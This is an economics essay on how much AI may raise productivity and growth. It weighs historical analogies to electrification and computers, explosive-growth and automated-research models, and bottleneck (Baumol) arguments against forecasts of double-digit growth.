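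Combining two of these numbers gives a rough ceiling on how much growth a J-curve could have hidden since ChatGPT's release. Messer puts companies' spending on generative AI in 2025 at $30 billion to $40 billion. If each dollar came with another $10.80 of intangible investment, as the highest estimate for computers implies, the uncounted total would be $324 billion to $432 billion, or 1.0 to 1.4 percent of US GDP. If all of it had appeared within three years, it would have lowered measured growth by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year. A J-curve could therefore have hidden a gain as large as the middle forecast, but not one of several points a year.

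Another test is whether measured TFP growth rises above its true rate once firms' spending on training and reorganization grows more slowly. If it hasn't done so after several years, the most likely explanation is that the spending created little of lasting value.

Data on individual firms could show sooner than national statistics whether the gains from language models are delayed or just smaller than forecast. If they are delayed, firms that reorganized around the models in 2023 or 2024 should eventually produce more per hour than similar firms that waited. The comparison should include firms that have since closed. Share prices could also help, but only for companies that use AI rather than sell it, since a seller's shares can rise simply because its customers are spending more. If early adopters are still behind in 2030, forecasters should lower the estimated gain rather than postpone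 it.

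## Electricity and computing as guides

Forecasters who expect the gains from AI to arrive late usually point to electricity and computers. American factories first ran machines on electric motors in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until after 1919. Computers were common in offices by the late 1980s, but the productivity surge economists link to them began around 1995. Some forecasters also use these histories to estimate how large the gain from AI will be.

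### One large motor or many small ones

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories powered their machines before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

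Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. The first factories to use it for machinery mostly kept their shafts and belts and replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but work inside went on as before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off the machines in any department that had no work. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

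Much larger gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the factory. They could also install overhead cranes, which the shafts had blocked. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers and found that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Firms with good results were probably more likely to report them, so the average gain may have been smaller.

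### Why the gains took so long

Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Paul David had made this delay famous in a 1990 essay, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which argued that computers would need time too. (A dynamo is an electric generator.)

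Much of the delay came from old factories that still worked. Suppose an existing shaft-driven mill costs 90 cents per yard of cloth to run. A new electric mill would cost 75 cents a yard to run, plus 20 cents a yard to pay for the building and machines. Anyone starting from scratch should build the electric mill, since a new shaft-driven one would cost about $1.10 a yard in total. But the owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so running it at 90 cents a yard is cheaper than replacing it at 95.

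Electricity also had to become cheaper and easier to buy. Its price fell substantially after about 1914, as utilities built large power stations and connected them to wider networks. Changes in regulation helped by freeing most utilities from control by town governments and making it easier to raise money for regional systems.

David and Wright attribute the productivity growth of the 1920s partly to expensive labor, as well as to electricity. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, but war and then new laws ended mass immigration. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labor and keep experienced workers, just as a strong economy encouraged them to build new plants. A company today could have equally useful technology without the same pressure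 to reorganize.

### What factory records show

For a long time, historians had to study electrification through industry totals because the original US census records of individual factories from that period no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used North Carolina state reports on 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised labor productivity by 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent relative to mills that did not. The study follows the same mills over time, so consistently good management at some mills does not distort the result, but management improvements that coincided with electrification could.

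The records support the main part of the older account. Mills that ran entirely on electricity had a much larger productivity advantage than mills that combined it with steam or water power. Extra machinery and power per worker explained little of the gain, which suggests that reorganization mattered more. Some other supposed benefits did not appear. Electrified mills were no more likely to run night shifts, and their cloth was no more valuable. Pay rose by about 4 percent for the best-paid workers but not for the lowest-paid.

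The size of the gain is harder to reconcile with the 1920s surge, when manufacturing TFP rose 76 percent over the decade. If every factory had electrified in those ten years and gained 9 percent, that would explain only about 15 percent of the rise (ln 1.09 ÷ ln 1.76). Growth-accounting studies that Damron cites, including one by Bakker and colleagues, attribute between a quarter and a half of the rise to electrification.

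Several things could explain the difference. Cotton mills may have gained less than other factories, and a comparison between mills misses benefits that all of them shared, such as cheaper machines from suppliers that had electrified. New factories may also have gained more than old ones. In other North Carolina industries, electrified plants produced over 30 percent more per worker than other plants, but the estimated advantage was smaller when Damron followed the same plants over time.

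Historians also disagree about why the surge was so widespread. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which David and Wright take as a sign of a common cause. Richard Langlois, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), attributes the broad gains to America's willingness to let new firms and methods displace old ones, rather than to electricity or the car. Broad growth fits both explanations, but David and Wright have some further evidence for theirs, since output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified fastest.

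### Computers and the Solow paradox

Solow's 1987 remark about computers and the productivity statistics became known as the Solow paradox, and productivity growth slowed further before it recovered. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US labor productivity grew 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1 percent from 1950 to 1972.

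One explanation was that statisticians were missing much of the benefit. Computers helped companies launch many more products, but price indexes usually include new products only after a delay and so miss some of the early improvement. By one rough estimate, new products rose from 9 to 46 percent of the items in an average American supermarket between 1975 and 1992. Yet productivity was also disappointing in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure.

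Another explanation was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national income between 1987 and 1993 and grew 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew 15 percent. Together they added

0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 = 0.26 percentage points a year

to output growth. This explains why computers did not produce a boom, but not why growth from other sources had fallen so far.

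David preferred a third explanation, that companies had not yet learned to use computers well. A personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, counting support, training and lost time. Even writing a letter involved style sheets, file servers and backup copies. Faster chips did little to reduce these costs, and more complicated software used up some of the extra speed.

Research on individual companies supports this view. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that large firms seemed to earn unusually high returns on computers, partly because computers lost value quickly. If the price of a given level of performance falls 20 percent a year, a $1,000 computer has to earn $200 a year just to make up for its loss in value. The firms had also hired more educated workers, trained them and reorganized, and most of the excess return disappeared once researchers accounted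 for these investments. As with electric motors, much of the benefit had come from the changes firms made alongside the new machines.

### Why the computer surge began and ended

US labor productivity growth rose from 1.4 percent a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, by Aghion and Bunel's figures. Using growth accounting, Oliner and Sichel attribute the increase to computing, whose contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points between the early 1990s and 1996–2001. Chip and computer makers became much more efficient, and other businesses bought more of their products because prices fell.

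Growth then fell to 1.0 percent a year in 2008–2017. The simplest explanation is that most of the easy gains were over, though that would only return growth to its old rate of 1.4 percent. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this pattern to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one. The 2008 financial crisis is one possible reason growth fell below 1.4 percent. Aghion and Bunel mention poor measurement and a shift toward entertainment, but put more weight on competition. In their view, a few technology giants first raised productivity and later became so dominant that they discouraged new firms.

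The economist Robert Gordon argues that computing was never likely to match electricity. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes how electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine and other inventions of the late nineteenth century changed how people ate, traveled, heated their homes and stayed healthy. Computers mainly changed communication, information and entertainment. Many of the earlier improvements, such as no longer having to carry water into the house, could also happen only once.

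The digital surge lasted only about a dozen years, whereas US TFP growth stayed near 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, according to estimates David cites. But this steadiness also fits poorly with Gordon's argument, since growth before 1929, while electricity was still spreading, was almost as fast as growth afterward. Bakker and colleagues likewise find that Gordon's great inventions were important but contributed less than he claimed.

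### Turning the histories into forecasts

To forecast by analogy, Aghion and Bunel subtract labor productivity growth before each surge from growth during it, and assume AI will raise growth by the same amount. The last column of the table instead uses the average of growth in the periods before and after the surge as the baseline.

| | Growth before | Growth during | Growth after | During minus before | During minus average of before and after |
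|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Digital technology, US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points | 1.0 point |

Over ten years, 0.8 points a year adds up to about 8 percent and 1.3 points to about 14 percent. These labor productivity gains correspond to roughly 0.5 and 0.9 points of TFP growth a year.

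The subtraction attributes everything that changed between two periods to one technology. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War, but much of Europe was still recovering in the early 1920s, so the 1.3 points for electricity are probably too high. The 0.8 points for computing could be too low, because computers were already adding to growth before 1996 and the figure measures only how much that contribution increased. Because language models started from almost nothing, computing's total contribution of 1.79 points during the surge may be a fairer comparison. However, that total includes growth from money that companies would otherwise have invested in something else.

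Goldman Sachs based its 1.5-point forecast on an analysis of tasks and used history to support it. In a passage that Cunningham quotes, the bank says 1.5 points is about the size of the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Its economists also find that productivity booms begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology.

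The date of the breakthrough is largely a matter of choice. Aghion and Bunel assume a 30-year delay and count from the 1990s, when systems that learn from data began to replace hand-written rules, so they expect gains from AI in the next few years. Counting 30 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the boom in 2052, and the bank's 20-year delay would put it in 2042. Electricity's starting date is also ambiguous. The American surge came 37 years after Edison began selling power, but 53 years after Werner von Siemens developed an early dynamo in 1866, the date Aghion (2025) uses in a lecture on waves of technology.

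A ten-year forecast therefore has to include the probability that the surge happens in that period. If a surge would add 1.3 points a year and has an even chance of falling within the decade, the expected gain is 0.65 points a year, even for someone who is sure that AI will eventually match electricity.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Language models are much cheaper to start using than electric motors were, because an office can use the computers and internet connection it already has. In North Carolina, factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, mainly because they had more capital. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to electrify. Attaching a large motor to the old shafts was the cheap first step, but it gained factories little. A company that gives its staff a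 chatbot and changes nothing else may be at the same stage.

AI is also improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. The equivalent cost for computers in the 1990s fell about 20 percent a year. Faster progress should shorten the delay, but it can also give companies a reason to wait. Suppose a firm could spend $1 million reorganizing around an AI agent and save $300,000 a year. If next year's agents will need half as much preparation, waiting a year loses the firm $300,000 in savings but cuts the cost of reorganizing by $500,000.

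Most companies that use language models do not need new buildings. The rebuilding happens mainly in software and in data centers, which a few large companies pay for. Old software can hold firms back much as old factories did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI helped much less in older parts of the code than in newer ones.

The range of work each technology affects is harder to compare. Electricity spread through almost all of manufacturing but had reached only 10 percent of American farms by 1930. Language models can help with office work in nearly every industry at once, including many tasks that earlier computers could not do because nobody could write exact instructions for them. Gordon's objection to computers still applies to physical work, since a language model cannot by itself lay bricks or lift a patient. Electricity, by contrast, helped to create new categories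 of household goods.

The clearest difference is in research. Baily and colleagues distinguish inventions like the light bulb from those that affect growth for longer, such as the dynamo, which led to many other inventions, and the microscope, which made new discoveries possible. Language models could resemble both the dynamo and the microscope. Carollo and colleagues point to AI's part in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and its use in protein research and developing better AI.

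Aghion and Bunel compare AI's possible effect on research with that of calculus and better lenses in the seventeenth century. Lenses revealed microorganisms, but doctors did not widely accept that germs cause disease until the nineteenth century, so a discovery can be important long before it raises output. A forecaster could not use either the 1.3-point or the 0.8-point figure to estimate how much AI would add to growth by speeding up research, because electricity and computers did not do research in the way that AI now can.

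The best reason to expect AI to raise productivity sooner than electricity did is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the reorganizing itself. A language model can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and help train the staff. If the need to make such changes caused most of the delay with earlier technologies, the delay for AI could be much shorter.

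A skeptic can reply that computing is the closer precedent. Computers also spread through offices, became cheaper every year and could run software that helped people reorganize, yet the productivity surge was smaller than the one Aghion and Bunel attribute to electricity and ended after about twelve years. People still had to decide who would do which job, which records to open up and whom to hold responsible for mistakes. Language models can advise on these decisions, but managers have to agree to them and employees have to accept them.

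### Inventions that fell short

Forecasters compare AI with steam, electricity and computers because those inventions succeeded. Nobody knew in advance that they would, so a fair comparison should also include inventions that looked just as promising but achieved less. Leaving those out creates a selection problem, because a sample of only successes makes success look normal.

Nuclear power, for example, was once promised to make electricity "too cheap to meter", as David recalls, but reactors now supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity, and people still pay for it. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but crossing the Atlantic on it remained expensive, and few people did. In the 1980s, many companies bought AI programs called "expert systems", which applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosing faults. The companies often found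 them too narrow and too expensive to keep up to date.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not solve the problem. Carollo and colleagues think AI meets the usual criteria, but economists have used similar criteria to classify lasers, chemical engineering and flexible manufacturing as general-purpose technologies. David and Wright worry that history may be too short for so many revolutions. The criteria can also exclude electricity, the best-known case. Petralia (2018) describes a patent study that rejected electricity as a general-purpose technology, but considers the evidence inconclusive. Either no invention meets the definition, or patents are a poor way to test it.

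Forecasters also choose which places and periods to draw their figures from. Aghion and Bunel take their figure for digital technology from the United States, but Western Europe could buy the same computers in the late 1990s and had no comparable surge in productivity growth. They take their figure for electricity from the twelve years when European growth was fastest, not from the whole half-century in which electricity spread.

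Counting only the successes could greatly overstate the gain to expect from a new invention. Suppose experts call ten inventions revolutionary. Two of them add 1.05 percentage points a year to growth during their surge (the average of 0.8 and 1.3), and the other eight add 0.05. The average for all ten is 0.25 points, about a quarter of the average for the two successes.

Language models are not a random choice from those ten, because people already use them widely and trials show that they save time on some tasks. Suppose evidence this good is five times as likely for an invention that will succeed as for one that won't. The odds of success then rise from 2 to 8 to 10 to 8, a probability of 56 percent, and the forecast is

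0.56 × 1.05 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.61 points a year.

The table shows how the result depends on the strength of the evidence.

| How much likelier the evidence is for a success | Probability of success | Labor productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 20% | 0.25 |
| 2 times | 33% | 0.38 |
| 5 times | 56% | 0.61 |
| 20 times | 83% | 0.88 |

These forecasts assume that if there is a surge, it will come within the forecast period. If there is only an even chance of that, 0.61 falls to about 0.33. The success rate of two in ten is also a guess, since nobody has a complete list of inventions that experts once expected to transform the economy. Wide use alone should not change the odds much, because people can adopt a tool that saves them little. Stronger evidence would be a pattern like the one in the North Carolina mills, with firms that rebuild their work around language models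 gaining much more than firms that only add them to their existing work.

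## Forecasts of much faster growth, and the bottleneck argument

If language models added the 1.3 percentage points a year that Aghion and Bunel attribute to electricity, US GDP growth would rise from about 2 percent a year to a little over 3 percent. Some economists and many people at AI companies expect growth of 10 percent or more, and Epoch AI reserves the term "explosive growth" for rates above 30 percent. Forecasters who predict such rates assume that AI removes a limit on growth, either the number of workers or the number of researchers, because higher exposure and larger time savings alone would not be enough.

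### When machines can do all the work

Companies that keep buying equipment eventually run short of people to use it. When 40 percent of income goes to capital, doubling the equipment without adding workers raises output by about 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32). The next doubling costs twice as much and brings the same percentage gain.

If machines could do everything that workers do, doubling the machines would double output. Some of that output could go into building more machines, and a shortage of people would no longer slow growth. In such an economy,

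growth = (share of output invested × annual output per dollar of capital) − share of capital that wears out each year.

The US economy has about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of annual output. If that ratio stayed the same, and the country invested 25 percent of output and lost 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, the economy would grow only 2.1 percent a year (0.25/3.5 − 0.05), about the same as today. If instead each dollar's worth of servers and robots produced a dollar of output a year and lost 15 percent of its value, and their owners invested 30 percent of output, growth would be 15 percent a year (0.30 × 1 − 0.15), even if technology stopped improving. Double-digit growth therefore requires machines that can replace people and are cheap relative to what they produce.

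AI could also speed up research, which would make the machines cheaper and better. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of both effects, conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research too would bring that increase sooner, but automating research alone might not cause it.

### Two models of near-total automation

Cunningham summarizes one such model, published by Korinek and Suh in 2024. In the model, a task's complexity is the computing power it requires, and AI can do any task below a certain complexity. That level rises exponentially, as the computing power of leading AI systems has. The results depend on whether tasks have a maximum complexity. If there is no maximum, people always have work that AI cannot do. If AI reaches a maximum in 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85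 percent because workers have to compete with plentiful machines.

In a faster version, AI reaches the maximum in five years and output doubles every four years, growing 19 percent a year. That is hardly more than in the 20-year version, so the speed of automation seems to affect when fast growth begins more than how fast it becomes.

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI built a model called GATE, in which the world economy grows about 30 percent a year by 2035. It links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic growth. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that makes households as well off as possible over their lifetimes. The planner would have put about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, roughly 34 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. Real investors have put in far less, so growth in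 the model starts from a much higher level of spending than actually occurred.

Erdil does not expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, he wrote that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer" and that the model might be wrong. Its designers intended it for qualitative insights, so the 30 percent figure is better read as a result of the model's assumptions than as Epoch AI's forecast.

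### What people at AI companies predict

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some well-known predictions from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas take "economic doublings" to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though two or three doublings over the decade would require growth of 15 to 23 percent a year.

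Predictions for the next few years are lower. Musk guessed in September 2026 that AI would roughly double US growth to about 4 percent in 2027 (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity (EconoTimes, *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030*, 2026). GDP would have to grow about 9 percent a year for four years to reach that level from $31 trillion today. Clark's figure is also close to the extreme Anthropic scenario, in which GDP is 32 percent above the roughly $33 trillion it might reach in 2030 without AI.

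Moll and Imas suggest that anyone making such a prediction should first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate that implies. An economy growing 16.6 percent a year would be ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average almost 25 percent a year over the next ten for the economy to grow tenfold in 15 years.

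### The bottleneck argument

The main objection to these forecasts is that making some tasks very cheap adds little to output if other tasks remain scarce. A hospital with free, instant medical records still needs nurses to bathe patients. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy replaces one kind of task with another. If it is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on a task when it becomes cheaper, and the scarce tasks limit total output.

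Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. At this value, people use only about 5 percent more of a task when its relative price falls 10 percent. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so this is one of the least certain numbers in the debate.

Suppose AI affects 30 percent of tasks, weighted by spending, and the cost of the other 70 percent stays the same. If c is the new cost of the affected tasks as a fraction of the old cost, the cost of a unit of output falls from 1 to

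(0.7 + 0.3 × c^0.5)^2.

When the cost of the affected tasks halves, c is 0.5 and the result is 0.83, so the same resources can produce 20 percent more (1/0.83). The table compares the results for larger cost reductions with those from the earlier approximation, which multiplies the share of tasks by the log gain.

| Fall in the cost of affected tasks | Gain in output | Gain by the simple approximation | Share of spending on affected tasks |
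|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| 90% | 58% | 100% | 12% |
| 99% | 88% | 298% | 4% |
| 100% (free) | 104% | no limit | 0% |

Even if the affected tasks cost nothing, output only doubles. The simple approximation has no such ceiling, because it keeps the tasks' weight at 30 percent however cheap they become, so each tenfold fall in their cost doubles output again (10^0.3 ≈ 2). The approximation works well for the moderate savings in most ten-year forecasts but greatly overestimates the gain from very large savings. Acemoglu's version, which uses the percentage fall in cost, underestimates the gain from very large savings. It gives a gain of 15 percent when costs halve and can never exceed 30 percent.

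The ceiling limits the level of output, so it doesn't rule out fast growth for a while. Doubling output over ten years adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth, and doubling it over five adds 15. But reaching the ceiling would require people to use AI for all of the affected work, at no cost. With full adoption, a 90 percent fall in cost over ten years would add 4.7 points a year.

### Baumol's cost disease

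The last column of the table is an example of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising, or musicians would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and industries where productivity hardly rises take up a growing share of spending.

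*On not feeling the AGI* quotes a reviewer of Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth who applied this argument to an economy with two products. If productivity doubles every year in one product and doesn't grow in the other, growth for the whole economy eventually falls toward zero. Suppose people begin by spending equally on the two products and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The economy then grows 37 percent in the first year, 13 percent in the fifth and 2.5 percent in the tenth. Faster progress in the first product would only make growth fade sooner.

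Farming is the usual historical example. Machines now do most of the work that once employed much of the population, and food became so cheap that agriculture shrank to around 1 percent of US GDP. Another tenfold rise in farm productivity would barely change GDP. Software's share of GDP could shrink in the same way if language models made it almost free to write.

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to tasks and call the slow-improving ones weak links. They infer how substitutable tasks are from evidence on how easily firms replace labor with capital. According to Korinek and colleagues, this evidence leads Jones and Tonetti to assume an elasticity even lower than 0.5.

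### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling depends on the elasticity and on how much work AI can take over. The table shows how many times larger output could become if AI made a given share of workers' tasks free and firms added equipment as fast as output grew. The elasticity of 0.61 corresponds to GATE's default setting, and 0.2 is an example of stronger bottlenecks.

| Elasticity | 30% of tasks | 50% of tasks | 62% of tasks | 90% of tasks |
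|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 12 | about 350 |

People who expect very fast growth can accept the bottleneck argument but reply that AI will do more than 30 percent of tasks. If AI did all cognitive work (62 percent of the total) at no cost, output could rise almost sevenfold at an elasticity of 0.5, or nearly 14 percent a year for 15 years. If robots also took over most physical work, the limit on output would be too high to matter for decades. People therefore disagree about growth in the 2030s mostly because they disagree about how many tasks will still need human workers, and for how long.

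In GATE, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth of 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. This result surprised Epoch AI's researchers. Five years of 20 percent growth multiplies output by 2.5, which is the most that automating 30 percent of tasks can achieve at GATE's elasticity. Growth that fast can therefore continue only if AI keeps automating more tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the result depends on how much slow progress on some tasks limits the gains from others. Another passage that Cunningham quotes gives growth of 12 percent with 40 percent of tasks automated, presumably under less favorable settings.

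### When AI does the research

Economists describe research with an ideas equation. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use,

growth rate of ideas = constant × research input ÷ (stock of ideas)^2.86.

The stock of ideas measures how productive technology makes a worker. Doubling research input doubles the growth rate of ideas, but new ideas become harder to find as the stock grows. The exponent of 2.86 comes from data on how much research has had to increase to keep technology improving at the same rate.

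Suppose a country permanently doubles its research compared with what it would otherwise have done. At first, ideas grow 3.3 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent. Growth then falls back toward its old rate, and the stock of ideas ends up 27 percent larger than it would have been (2^(1/2.86) = 1.27). It takes about 11 years to get half of that gain.

The Anthropic model has no such jump, because AI adds to research only by making the economy larger, and physical tasks still limit research. So even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas gains only 0.6 percent by 2030, a figure that Korinek and colleagues say is probably a lower bound. The productivity gain per task that they assume for 2030 already includes any benefit from AI improving itself.

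For growth to keep accelerating, research input has to rise faster than ideas become harder to find. With an exponent of 2.86, each doubling of technology has to bring more than a sevenfold rise in research input (2^2.86 = 7.3). Doubling technology roughly doubles GDP and therefore the research budget, which is far too little. AI systems that do research could make up the difference, because they become better and cheaper as technology improves, and a company can run as many copies as its computers can handle.

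*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two effects. Progress in one field of research, such as chips, helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops outweigh the difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other fields leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which output would become infinite. At that point the model no longer describes a possible economy. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

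Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the Anthropic scenarios. In a profile by Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion even sooner, within three years. The Anthropic model and the simulation differ so much because the simulation is built around the feedback from research to AI, which the Anthropic model leaves out.

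Nobody yet knows whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain accelerating progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance at about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and the chip production loop, which has the best odds, also requires new factories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work the task of measuring the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included.

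Skeptics point to the long decline in how much each researcher achieves. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that this decline severely weakens forecasts in which research speeds up further research. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply that growth can still explode if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly enough, and they get explosive growth in calculations that include the measured decline. The foundation objects that this requires several very large assumptions. Productivity may be falling in AI research too. EconoTimes describes a chart in which gains on an index tracked by METR fell from 6.58 points per billion dollars of AI spending in 2024 to 0.76 in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that spending probably went to serving customers rather than research, so research productivity may have fallen less than these figures imply.

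Research also has physical bottlenecks. Ben Jones and co-authors estimate, according to EconoTimes, that if AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. If experiments take up a quarter of the time needed to develop a drug, making everything else instant would speed up development only fourfold. Much of the research that raises living standards, including work on medicines, batteries and crops, depends on physical experiments.

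### Evidence from mathematics and AI laboratories

AI has had its most dramatic effect on research in mathematics, which has almost no physical bottleneck. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) describes a wave of AI results in 2026, including solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and many other long-standing conjectures. Forecasts that assume AI cannot make discoveries are therefore out of date. Korinek and colleagues' estimate for 2030 would be too low if AI made similar advances in fields that matter more for production.

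The results are weaker evidence about GDP, because a proof is finished when someone has checked it, whereas a new material has to work in a laboratory, then in a factory, and then sell at a price customers will pay. Moll and Imas cite the Navier–Stokes solution as a sign that an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they still expect economic growth to stay in single digits.

AI research is a better test of the feedback loop, and the leading laboratories have given different accounts. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to an October article in Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress,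 although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in November.

The two companies' figures can both be right, because Anthropic's measures the share of work that AI leads and Google DeepMind's measures the speed of the result. The bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5 implies that AI that did 26 percent of research tasks at no cost would raise research output by at most 83 percent. Halving the cost of those tasks would raise output by 17 percent, which a laboratory could easily miss in an index that was already rising. To detect a feedback loop, a forecaster would need to see progress per dollar of research spending increase as AI's share of the work grows.

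### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, and they show that a slightly extended textbook model can produce it. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. Moll has also bet against growth of 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at the same time.

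One condition for much faster growth is fast automation across the whole economy. Language models cannot do physical work without capable robots, and even in offices, people spent only 5.3 percent of all work hours using AI in August 2026. The best counterargument is that adoption may not stay gradual. In other work that EconoTimes describes, Imas and co-authors argue that once AI agents can coordinate well enough inside a firm, employment, wages and market concentration could change abruptly.

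Much faster growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Moll and Imas expect spending to move toward messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. This is Baumol's argument, and the objection is again that AI may eventually automate most tasks. Some bottlenecks would remain even then. Robots could build houses but could not add land in the center of Paris, and a family that wants a human teacher would not accept an AI, however cheap.

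Someone must also buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. If wages fell by 85 percent, as in Korinek and Suh's model, most workers could afford very little. The owners of machines could still absorb much of the output by buying more machines, but only as long as they expected demand for what those machines would make. Current spending data give optimists some support. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that AI investment implies 5 to 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030, or about 1 to 12 points a year over four years. This estimate reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

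The fourth condition is that AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. This seems the least restrictive of the five. If the economy would otherwise grow 15 percent in a year, an incident that cost 5 percent of output would lower growth to about 9 percent. Growth would recover afterward unless the losses kept growing or fear of attacks made firms disconnect their AI systems.

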